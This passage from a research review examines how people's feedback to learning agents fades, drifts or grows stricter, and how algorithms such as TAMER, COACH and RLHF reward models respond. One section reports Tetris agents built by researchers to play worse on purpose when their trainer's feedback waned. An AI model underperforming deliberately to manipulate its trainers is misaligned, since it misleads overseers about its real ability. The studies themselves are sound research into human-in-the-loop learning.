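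A combination of a fixed standard and a comparison with the past would fit the feedback better. The trainers had asked for the fastest permitted route, so a detour was a mistake whatever the dog had done before. If the penalty for that mistake was about 18 points, trainers gave the formerly bad dog a bonus of about 28 points for improving, but gave the formerly good dog no detectable extra penalty for getting worse. Perhaps they forgave the formerly good dog's first lapse, while the alright dog had made the same mistake three times and may have seemed to be ignoring them.

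Trainers also differed a lot. Half the responses to the formerly bad dog were at or above 24, but the mean was only 9.8, so some trainers must have punished a step that others rewarded. Because trainers had heard in advance whether their dog was good or bad, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the dog's reputation from the effect of its behaviour.

### Misbehaving for attention

If people give less feedback because they think the learner has been taught enough, those who don't know they are teaching should have no such reason to cut back. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested this in *How humans teach agents* with students who gave feedback to an agent learning Tetris with TAMER. Twenty-seven students knew they were training it, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording.

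The main hypothesis was that trainers would give much less feedback once the agent was doing reasonably well, but the two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data, were 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance, both in favour of no difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that teachers stop giving feedback when they feel the job is done, because the instructions told trainers to press a key when the agent made a good or bad move, which left little room to stop commenting on good ones. In their next experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to give feedback only if they felt it was necessary.

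In that experiment, some agents deliberately chose worse moves when their trainer's feedback became less frequent. Others misbehaved on a schedule copied from another trainer's session, and a third group always chose the move they predicted would get the best feedback. Knox and colleagues expected misbehaviour to attract the trainer's attention and so give the agent more examples to learn from.

Across all trainers, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at successful trainers, whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines per game, because deliberate mistakes hardly stand out in an agent that plays badly anyway. Among these, the ten whose agents reacted to waning feedback gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 with well-behaved agents. The difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1), and selecting trainers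 by how well their training had gone weakens the evidence further.

When Knox and colleagues tested what the agents had learned, with every agent making its best moves, those that had behaved well throughout cleared significantly more lines than those that had misbehaved. One possible reason is that feedback on bad moves teaches an agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to tell good moves from the best. Misbehaviour may also have frustrated the trainers and made their feedback worse.

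### What trainers notice

Trainers have to notice that a learner is improving before they can become satisfied with it or expect more of it, and they seem to be good at noticing. In the first experiment with an improving dog, trainers' daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, according to Ho and colleagues' 2019 paper. Trainers were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The 2019 paper reports a correlation of 0.44 for these judgments, although the 2015 paper reported 0.85 for what appears to be the same experiment.

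*Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) showed 34 people videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning. The viewers gave the robots no feedback. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned closely followed its actual progress, but their explanations attributed a good deal of human-like thought to the robots. Some viewers said a robot was dividing the room into four quadrants or calculating the best route. In an earlier round of interviews, people thought an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. People can evidently see that an agent is improving while misunderstanding its goal.

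People can also see learning where there is none. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot was not learning from the interaction, but its gaze, responsiveness and scripted behaviour were enough to make people adapt their teaching by exaggerating their demonstrations and changing their timing. Every trainer of Ho's scripted dog also rated it as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback. Changes in feedback therefore depend on how the learner appears to be doing, which a scripted experiment can control precisely.

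Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, used this approach with a real robot arm. Sixty people watched it place coloured shapes into matching holes and could push it towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. They believed it was learning from them, but it was following a script that would succeed in either 25% or 75% of its 64 attempts without their help.

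In a study by Wang and colleagues, people were more likely to give the competent robot corrections it did not need, and more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent one. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and miss some of its mistakes, and would interfere unnecessarily with the incompetent one. People were also more sensitive to flaws in the competent robot's movements, except when those movements disguised where it was heading.

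This looks like a higher standard for a better performer, as in the dog experiment, but here it led to errors. A person who redirected the arm when it was already going to the right hole was wrong about what it would do. Effort may also have mattered, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one only 16. Each person saw only one level of competence, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond as one robot improves.

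Feedback can also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's improvement. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examines real-time feedback from 50 people on agents playing Bowling and two search games. Within a single stretch of play, people gave very different feedback on near-identical behaviour at different moments, which the paper treats as inconsistency. A gradual rise in standards could not easily explain such rapid changes, so when the same action receives different ratings, the learner's progress is not necessarily the cause.

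### Satisfaction, fatigue, boredom or a higher standard

Fatigue is the simplest explanation for people giving less feedback over time, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that it could explain the decline in earlier studies. It could also explain some of the drop in praise for Ho's improving dog, since trainers rated one nearly identical walk after another. A comparison group whose dog stayed mediocre for just as long would have helped to test this. But fatigue doesn't explain why Sophie's trainers gave more feedback as the session went on, or why people rated the same step differently after equally long training.

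Boredom is most plausible for Cobot, because its users were in LambdaMOO to enjoy themselves and nobody was paying them to train it. Sophie's trainers, by contrast, could earn more if it learned the task.

Satisfaction fits the behaviour of M and S, and it would also explain why successful Tetris trainers gave somewhat more feedback when a capable agent began to misbehave. A satisfied trainer, unlike an exhausted one, has a reason to give feedback again when something goes wrong. A better test would have an agent perform well for a long time and then relapse. If feedback promptly returned to its original level, fatigue would be an unlikely cause of the earlier drop.

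A higher standard explains why the same behaviour can earn praise at one time and criticism at another, but it doesn't require the trainer to say less. A trainer may also do both, no longer commenting on what the learner does reliably while becoming stricter about its remaining mistakes. The evidence for changing standards is stronger than the evidence for any single explanation of silence, because the dog experiment varied the learner's past while keeping the judged step the same.

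In all of these studies, the learner was getting closer to behaviour that its trainer wanted and could recognise. M knew what M liked, and the dogs' trainers knew the correct route. Some of the Tetris agents cleared more than 100 lines per game and may have played better than their trainers, who could still see whether a piece fitted. The trainers' silence and severity are therefore evidence about how people respond to success they can recognise, but they don't show how feedback changes when people can no longer recognise it.

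## What changing feedback does to the learning agent

Reducing praise as a learner improves can be good teaching, and some algorithms learn well from this feedback. Others may stop performing the praised behaviour when given the same feedback, because they make different assumptions about what it measures.

### Feedback as a fixed score

TAMER, the framework behind the Tetris agents, treats feedback as a measure of how good an action is in a given state. Knox and colleagues assume that the trainer has an internal function H(s, a), which gives the value of action a in state s, and that each button press is a sample of it. The learner fits an estimate, Ĥ, to these samples and takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't add up future praise, because a person judging a move has presumably already considered its consequences. The learner therefore has no incentive to repeat a sequence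 of actions just to collect more praise.

For a single action in a single state, the update amounts to:

Ĥ ← Ĥ + α(f − Ĥ)

Here f is the latest feedback and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The estimate moves towards f, so weaker praise than expected lowers it. This makes sense if the trainer's scores are fixed, but not if they depend on the learner's policy.

Suppose a learner can choose among three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, and the trainer rates each action by its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* uses a similar case to show that the middle action can earn praise at first and punishment later. The trainer rates it +5 when the learner always takes the worst action (V = 0) and −5 when the learner always takes the best (V = 10). If the learner takes the best action with probability p and the worst action otherwise,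 V is 10p and praise for the best action is 10 − 10p.

| How often the learner takes the best action | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| 50% | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| 90% | −9 | −4 | +1 |
| 99% | −9.9 | −4.9 | +0.1 |

The best action gets the highest feedback in every row, so a learner that kept all three scores up to date would always choose it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason why TAMER might cope with changing feedback. But a learner only gets feedback on the actions it takes. Suppose it tried the middle action early on, stored a score of 5, and then settled on the best action. The best action's score would fall towards 0.1 while the middle action's stayed at 5, and TAMER would eventually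 switch to the middle action. Scolding might then bring it back, but the trainer's own fading praise would have caused the switch.

A trainer who stops giving feedback may do less harm than one who keeps giving faint praise. According to Shah and colleagues, the learner in the original version of TAMER skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, so its stored scores stay the same. Faint praise still triggers updates, and these lower the scores.

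### Feedback as an advantage

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is designed for feedback that measures advantage. It stores no estimate of the trainer's scores and instead uses each piece of feedback to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α ∇θπ(s, a) × f / π(s, a)

The parameters θ determine the policy, and changing them in the direction ∇θπ(s, a) makes action a more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for frequent actions receiving feedback more often. Positive feedback always makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing.

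MacGlashan and colleagues show that this rule converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback satisfies:

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Here v(s) can be anything that doesn't depend on the action. Adding the same amount to the feedback on every action has no effect on average, because the action probabilities must add up to one and the resulting updates cancel out. A trainer can rate actions by their full value (v = 0), by their advantage (v = V), or against some stricter standard. This matters because people don't give exact advantages. The trainers of the virtual dog that stayed mediocre, for example, scolded it for a step whose advantage was zero. That severity doesn't change COACH's average update if it applies equally to every action, but it can if the trainer reserves it for some of them.

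In the three-action example, suppose COACH stores a preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities with softmax, as MacGlashan and colleagues did in their simulations. Praise for the best action then raises its preference by α × f × (1 − p). As p goes from 50% to 90% to 99%, the step shrinks from 2.5α to 0.1α to 0.001α. Learning slows as the behaviour approaches the target, but faint praise never reverses it.

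The condition is still hard for the trainer to meet. Q(s, a) depends on what the learner does next, so the trainer has to anticipate the learner's behaviour, and can only estimate its policy by watching. A trainer who underrates the learner, like the judge who kept the self-driving car off the cliff road, makes errors that do not cancel out.

Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH ignores the discount factor γ. Their example is a learner that can go right for an immediate 10 points or left for 4 points followed by 10 more. Going left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges when feedback is a one-step reward, a judgment of whether the action was correct, or an advantage. The proofs assume that the trainer gives that feedback consistently and correctly.

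### Three algorithms and a forgetful robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER, COACH and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises accumulated reward, in a small simulated grid. The learner had to reach a goal while avoiding six forbidden squares. They gave each algorithm three kinds of computer-generated feedback and ran every combination 99 times.

When the feedback was an ordinary reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for forbidden squares, Q-learning did well and TAMER could fail to learn. COACH also did badly until feedback could affect earlier actions. When the feedback was a fixed score for each action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while Q-learning kept collecting praise and avoided finishing the task. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best. 14% of Q-learning runs still performed poorly after 100 attempts, and 29% of TAMER runs never improved.

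This test used a simplified version of TAMER that added each new piece of feedback to a running total. Faint praise cannot lower a score in that version, so the 29% must have failed for a different reason than the one in the three-action example. Results also vary between simulations. In the larger grid that Shah and colleagues used, TAMER again had difficulty with advantage feedback, but Q-learning handled it well.

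MacGlashan and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of unlearning with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained it to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball and to move forward if it could see only a cylinder. Using TAMER, the trainer first gave many rapid rewards for staying near the ball, then taught the robot to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single, milder reward for this, it drove forward.

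The rapid rewards had added up to a high score for staying. The single reward was much lower than that score, so it pulled the score for staying below the score for moving forward. For example, if staying had a score of 5, moving had 4 and the learning rate was 0.5, a reward of 1 would lower the score for staying to 3. With COACH, any reward for staying would have strengthened the behaviour.

The researchers built this scenario to expose the flaw, and the trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew how both algorithms worked. The scenario shows that unlearning can happen, but not how often an ordinary trainer would cause it. The same trainer taught the robot five other behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, by withdrawing praise as parts of the behaviour became reliable. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and kept forgetting earlier lessons.

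At least one of TAMER's failures on the robot had a cause other than misread praise. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward for the whole sequence. COACH could spread that reward over several minutes of past actions, but TAMER spread it over less than a second.

### How earlier performances distort ratings

A *contrast effect* is a shift in judgement away from whatever the judge saw before. Someone who has just watched an expert will rate an average performance lower, and someone who has just watched a beginner will rate it higher. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence of contrast effects in gymnastics judging, financial markets and speed dating, and tests for them in ratings of AI players of the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout.

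In six randomised trials, 900 people recruited online each watched two recorded games and rated the play in each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"), without seeing the score. The second game always showed a mediocre player, who scored about half as much as the best available player. The first showed a weak player (about 10% of the best score), another mediocre player, or an expert. After attention checks, between 99 and 115 of the 150 recruits remained in each trial.

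In all three games, people rated the mediocre player higher than a baseline after watching the weak player and lower after watching the expert. The baseline was the control group's rating of mediocre play in the first game they watched, so second ratings are being compared with first ratings. But a general tendency to rate the second game more kindly or more harshly could not have moved ratings in both directions.

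In another Pong trial, people could see the score. The weak player still made the mediocre one look better, but the expert's effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.069). Showing people the score may therefore weaken the contrast effect without removing it.

Ramesh and colleagues also varied how much training the Pong player had completed. The effect appeared for players at 40% and 60% of a full training run, but at 80% the overall difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.24). They suggest that people could barely tell the 80% player from the expert. This would explain why watching the expert made little difference, but not why watching the weak player had no clear effect either, since the weak player should have looked obviously different from the 80% player. The individual comparisons narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054 and 0.063), so the effect may have been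 present but smaller.

### Simulated trainers who grow stricter

The second part of the study asked what such feedback would do to a learner. No people took part. Ramesh and colleagues took the game's true reward for each action, Rₑ, and multiplied it by a factor L that depended on the learner's highest score so far, C:

Rₕ = L(C) × Rₑ

L began at 1 and fell towards 0 as the high score rose, so the same achievement earned less and less reward. In Pong, which also has penalties, the simulated trainer punished mistakes lightly at first and more heavily later. L fell linearly or exponentially, and the trainer updated it at every new high score, every 2 million steps, or once, halfway through the 10 million steps of training. The learner used A2C, an algorithm that maximises accumulated reward. The scores below are averages over the last million steps, measured with the game's true reward.

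| Trainer's standard | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Changes once, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Changes once, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Changes every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Changes every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Changes at every high score, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
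| Changes at every high score, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

Frequent changes to the feedback usually lowered the agent's score severely. In Pong the score fell from 15.4 to −20.3, close to the minimum of −21, and in Breakout it fell by more than 80% in both conditions with frequent changes. A single linear change did no harm in any game and doubled the score in Beam Rider. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that learning gets worse as the standard changes more often and more sharply.

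The results varied by game. In Breakout, a single exponential change reduced the score from 24.2 to 0.4. In Pong and Space Invaders, when the standard changed at every high score, exponential changes did less damage than linear ones. In Beam Rider, the learner did slightly better with frequent linear changes than with a standard that never changed. These averages come without a margin of error, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

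Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so it isn't obvious why stricter trainers should cause collapse. The trouble comes from changing that number during training. A2C compares the rewards it gets with a running prediction of them, and if rewards keep shrinking, good play may keep earning less than predicted. Rewards close to zero also leave little to learn from. Ramesh and colleagues did not test these explanations, nor did they try COACH, which would at least have avoided treating the feedback as a reward to accumulate.

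The simulated trainer is a poor model of the people in the first part of the study. It judges the learner against the learner's best score so far, so its standard never falls, even if the learner's play collapses. Real contrast effects work in both directions, so a run of bad games should make people more generous. People should also overrate a learner that improves steadily, because each performance follows a weaker one. Ramesh and colleagues reply that Atari learners improve unevenly, and that trainers will underrate ordinary play after a spike of good play. That is reasonable, but it supports simulating a trainer whose standard rises and falls.

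The size of the distortion is also an assumption. Ramesh and colleagues did not derive L from the human ratings, and nothing in those ratings indicates that people's praise shrinks almost to nothing. The participants rated whole games, while the simulated trainer rescaled the exact reward for every action and never misjudged one. The simulations are good evidence that a reward-maximising learner can be fragile when the scale of its reward keeps changing, but they give little indication of how much damage human contrast effects do.

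### Later methods and untrained trainers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. This version, Deep COACH, learned two tasks in Minecraft, walking to a gold block and patrolling the edge of a room, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Most of the early feedback on the gold block task was negative. Feedback declined on both tasks as the learner improved, and it had almost stopped by the end of the patrol task, but the learner kept patrolling.

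The original COACH did much worse on these tasks. It sometimes favored one action so strongly that no amount of punishment could change its behavior. Arumugam and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the policy for keeping its probabilities fairly even, so that a few corrections could change what it did. Deep TAMER learned to reach the gold block reliably, so treating feedback as a fixed score doesn't always prevent learning. On the patrol task, it stopped often, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but nearly always corrected itself.

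Arumugam and colleagues attribute Deep COACH's lapses to updates from its replay memory, which stores and reuses old feedback. They adjusted for changes in the learner's action probabilities since the feedback was given, but not for changes in what the feedback meant. Praise for a middling action in the first minute may be out of date by the tenth, so replay could bring back some of TAMER's problem with stale scores. This is hard to judge because the study's only trainers were two of its authors.

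*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) points out that most earlier studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. The team recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithms. Each person watched learners play three games (Bowling, a maze with hidden treasure, and hide-and-seek) and rated them by moving a mouse up and down a scale. The system added these ratings to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the ratings so that it could take over from the person after ten minutes.

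In the two harder games, this raised the learner's success rate by up to 30 percentage points over training on the game's reward alone. The network that replaced the trainer was built on the same assumption as TAMER, that a given action in a given state always deserves the same rating. The game's reward may have made that assumption safer, since finding the treasure earned 10 points no matter how jaded the trainer had become.

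*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the feedback from those 50 people but doesn't assume that they rated on a fixed scale. It compares ratings only if they fall within the same five seconds, and treats small differences as ties. If a trainer has become stricter over the past few minutes, both ratings in a pair will be lower by about the same amount, and the comparison will be unaffected. A reward model trained on these comparisons guides the learner once the trainer has left. Removing the five-second limit made the learners perform worse, which suggests that drifting standards had been part of the problem.

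Correcting for drift worked well with good trainers, but it did not improve the judgements of weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues had tested all the trainers' reflexes and spatial reasoning, and those with higher scores tended to train better learners. With feedback from the 15 highest scorers, *Pref-GUIDE* beat *GUIDE* in all three games. With feedback from all 50 trainers, it fell slightly behind *GUIDE* in the treasure hunt.

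A second version has the 50 reward models vote on each comparison. It performed best in every game, both with the top 15 trainers and with all of them, and it beat an expert-designed reward in the two harder games. But a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the models share.

### When the teacher ranks the actions wrongly

All these methods assume that the feedback ranks the actions correctly, even if the teacher's standard shifts. Suppose instead that the teacher in the three-action example mistakenly believes that the middle action is worth 10 and the best one only 5. Their feedback fits COACH's convergence condition, except that Q is now the teacher's mistaken estimate. The learner will settle on the middle action, and the teacher will then give it −5 whenever it tries the best one.

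Comparing ratings within five-second windows would not help, because the teacher would prefer the middle action in each one. E-COACH would not help either, because its guarantee covers only correct feedback. Knox and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a trainer's understanding of the task may be flawed, though they expect it to become more accurate over time. That expectation is reasonable for Tetris, where a bad placement soon leaves a visible gap, but less so when the teacher cannot see the merits of the learner's best actions.

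As the learner took the middle action more often, the teacher's praise would fade from 5 to 1 to 0.1, just as it does when a learner masters the right action, so the pattern of feedback would not reveal the mistake either.

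## Preference labels collected over the course of training

Comparisons avoid the problem of fading praise, because a judge who has become stricter about everything can still pick the better of two clips. But as the learner improves, more of the pairs consist of two good clips. Judges may then find it harder to choose, and the learner may learn less from their choices.

### Ten rounds of comparisons

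Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, collected human comparisons during training. They trained simulated two-legged walkers to stand, walk and run, with ten rounds of feedback on each task. In each round, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or answer "cannot tell", and the majority's answer became the label. The reward model learned from 100 of these labels per round. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000.

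The researchers also trained walkers with a simulated perfect judge that followed the task's built-in scoring rule. The table gives each walker's score as a fraction of what a learner trained directly on that rule achieved over the same steps.

| Task | After one round: people | After one round: perfect judge | Up to step 190,000: people | Up to step 190,000: perfect judge | After step 190,000: people | After step 190,000: perfect judge |
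|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

(The 1.01 for running does not mean that the walker could run. The learner it was compared with had presumably hardly begun to run either.)

In the first round, people and the perfect judge labeled the same clips of random movement. People's labels produced better walkers on all three tasks, although they matched the perfect judge's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain this. The perfect judge never declared a tie, so it always ranked one random clip above the other, while people often said that neither was better.

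By the end of training, the walkers trained on the perfect judge's labels were ahead on every task. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide a learner once its behaviour is close to the target. That may be true, but several of their own results don't fit this conclusion well.

The two sets of walkers did about equally well while people were giving feedback. The gap opened only after labelling stopped, when the learners spent another 310,000 steps optimising reward models that no longer changed. Any flaw in a reward model matters more then, and the flaw could have come from labels in any round.

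People's labels matched the perfect judge's less often in the last two rounds for walking, but slightly more often for standing and running. Yet standing had by far the largest gap in performance. People also agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. "Cannot tell" won the vote on 27 pairs in the first round and on no more than that in any later round. Metcalf and colleagues list as a main finding that the comparisons became challenging for people, but in discussing agreement they suggest that the comparisons became easier.

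The comparisons may have become easier because of how the researchers chose the clips. They drew pairs from a store of the learner's past behaviour, so a pair shown late in training could include a competent walk and a fall from much earlier. People would agree about that pair, but their agreement would be little evidence of how well they compare two competent walks.

The scoring rule is also the perfect judge's standard, so people with a different idea of what good standing looks like would score lower however carefully they judged. One walker that people trained to walk was running, with both feet off the ground, and the one they trained to run may have been walking. People may have missed the difference, or the instructions may not have led them to look for it.

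The researchers could have tested whether late labels were worse by repeating their first-round test at the end of training. People and the perfect judge would have labelled the same late clips, and two copies of the same walker would then have been trained, one on each set of labels.

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether keeping only the pairs people agree on helps. Training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave scores of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for a random selection. Training on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst scores on all three tasks. The pairs with high agreement are probably the obvious ones, and training a reward model requires difficult ones too. But they tested only first-round labels, so the results don't show whether filtering would have helped later.

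### Early evidence from chatbots

Language-model developers saw comparisons become harder at about the time RLHF became standard. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for a chatbot in 14 weekly batches. Judges wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated their choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". As better versions of the chatbot supplied the answers, the share of pairs in the lowest category rose "dramatically" and the share in the highest fell, though the paper gives no percentages.

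Touvron and colleagues explain that it is hard to choose between two equally good answers. But they had also asked judges to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, which could have made the judges less certain even if the chatbot had stayed the same. The average length of an example also nearly doubled, and new judges kept joining.

The reward model for helpfulness predicted people's choices 81% of the time when they rated one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time in the lowest category of preference strength. Its average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of pairs. It would be 68% if the pairs were split evenly between these two categories, but would fall to 60% if four-fifths were in the lowest, even if people judged each kind of pair as well as before.

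Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a similar decline at Anthropic. They collected comparisons of answers from an initial model, then of answers a reward model picked as the best of several (usually 16), and finally of answers from a series of RLHF models updated roughly weekly. Their final reward model correctly predicted people's choices 74% of the time for the first group, 70% for the second and 67% for the third. They had already discarded comparisons in which people expressed the weakest preference, so near-ties alone do not explain the decline.

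They suggest three reasons why the reward model's accuracy falls when both answers score highly. Telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the reward model has seen fewer of them, and two very good answers tend to be close in quality. Their data don't show how much each reason contributes. The percentages also measure only how well the model predicted people's choices, not whether those choices were right.

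However, harder comparisons were at least as useful for training. Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only answers from the initial model and the other using an even mix of all three groups. People clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mix.

The Bradley-Terry model helps to explain why. If judges prefer answer A with probability p, then n comparisons estimate the gap between the two answers' scores with a standard error of about:

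1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

To reduce the standard error of the estimated gap between two answers to 0.1, a researcher needs 400 comparisons if judges are evenly split, about 1,100 if they prefer answer A 90% of the time, and about 10,100 if they prefer it 99% of the time. Large gaps are therefore hard to distinguish from enormous ones, because judges almost always prefer the same answer in both cases. An even split is good evidence that the gap is small, even though it gives little evidence about which answer is better.

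A split among judges is useful only if the two answers really are close in quality. If judges are split because they cannot see a fatal error in one answer, the reward model will learn just as precisely that the two are equally good.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes the developers of Llama 3, a later Meta model, as saying they removed pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. This may reduce noise, but it also makes the remaining labels a poor record of how hard the judges' task has become.

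### Newer models and steadier judges

More recent evidence does not show a general decline. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots. Between September and December 2024, the team trained four reward models, adding a new batch of comparisons each time. Each model's accuracy at predicting people's choices was measured on its newest batch, and it was no lower at the end than at the start. It was 72.5%, 72.1%, 72.5% and 74.2% when judges read existing conversations, and 60.8%, 64.4%, 62.8% and 66.9% when judges chatted with the characters themselves.

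Older reward models did badly on newer batches, though. The September model was right only 50 to 51% of the time on the later live chats, about the same as chance. New labels remained as predictable as earlier ones had been, but they went out of date within weeks. The judges were choosing the more engaging reply, which is largely a matter of taste, so this is weak evidence about tasks where a model's knowledge can exceed its judge's.

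Nie and colleagues also found no clear benefit from filtering by agreement. A reward model trained only on pairs where three judges agreed scored 70.9% on other unanimous pairs, against 71.0% for one trained on a randomly chosen judge's verdict for every pair. Their twelfth chatbot illustrates the other possible explanation for the late gap in the walker study. A reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but a measure of how much people used it fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against the reward model.

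Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people judge each of about 30,000 replies, mostly from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. In a pilot study, people had struggled to rank two reasonable replies consistently, and the researchers concluded that forcing a choice would add noise and reduce agreement. They instead asked a yes-or-no question about whether each reply was reasonable, so the answers don't show which of two reasonable replies is better.

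We can infer little about the trend from a single agreement rate. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% between human judges on 300 comparisons, above the 60 to 75% it cites as a benchmark. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the people they hired about 63% of the time. The judges, prompts and answers differed between the two studies, so the higher figure does not mean that judging has become easier.

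Holding the models fixed and checking whether the judges change is more informative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) does this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can reject both answers as bad. For more than a year, voters became harsher towards pairs of models that had not changed. Individual voters grew pickier over time, and later newcomers started out pickier than earlier ones. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and the way the site ran the models do not explain this. Yet in 2024, when voters did choose between two answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

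Standards can therefore rise without comparisons becoming less accurate. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes ended close to where it began even though models improved greatly, so someone tracking only that share might have concluded that they had barely improved. But voters' steady performance when comparing old models does not show how well they can compare new ones.

### What judges believe about the learner

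Two people can watch the same clips, notice the same things and still disagree, because they expect different things of the learner. Dandekar and colleagues, whose example of a self-driving car on a cliff road appeared earlier, build this into a model of preferences. They give each clip the score

Σ γᵗ A_b(sₜ, aₜ)

where A_b(sₜ, aₜ) is the advantage of the action taken at step t, assuming that the learner will afterwards follow b, the policy the judge expects of it. The difference between two clips' scores then determines the chance of preferring one to the other, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Other models of preference add up the rewards within each clip or assume that the learner will behave perfectly afterwards.

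A judge's best belief is the one whose preferences lead the learner to the best policy it can reach. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a judge misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the learner's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 point could lower the return by up to 100 points. The proof assumes that judges express their preferences without noise and that the learner obeys all of them.

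They tested the idea in a simulated grid with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs worth −200. The learner sometimes acted at random, and simulated judges made different assumptions about how often it did. The table shows the learner's average return after training.

| Judge's assumption about random actions | Actual rate: 0% | Actual rate: 10% | Actual rate: 30% | Actual rate: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
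| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the learner did best when the judge had an accurate belief about how often it acted at random. The exception was the learner that acted at random 10% of the time, which did better with a judge who thought it was flawless. The largest loss came from underrating a flawless learner, whose return fell from 7.92 to 1.71 when the judge expected 30% of its actions to be random. Judges who still think of a learner as it was early in training could make this kind of mistake.

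Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's preferences. They recruited 259 people online and showed some a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After removing people who failed attention checks and equalising the groups, the researchers analysed 138 responses, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

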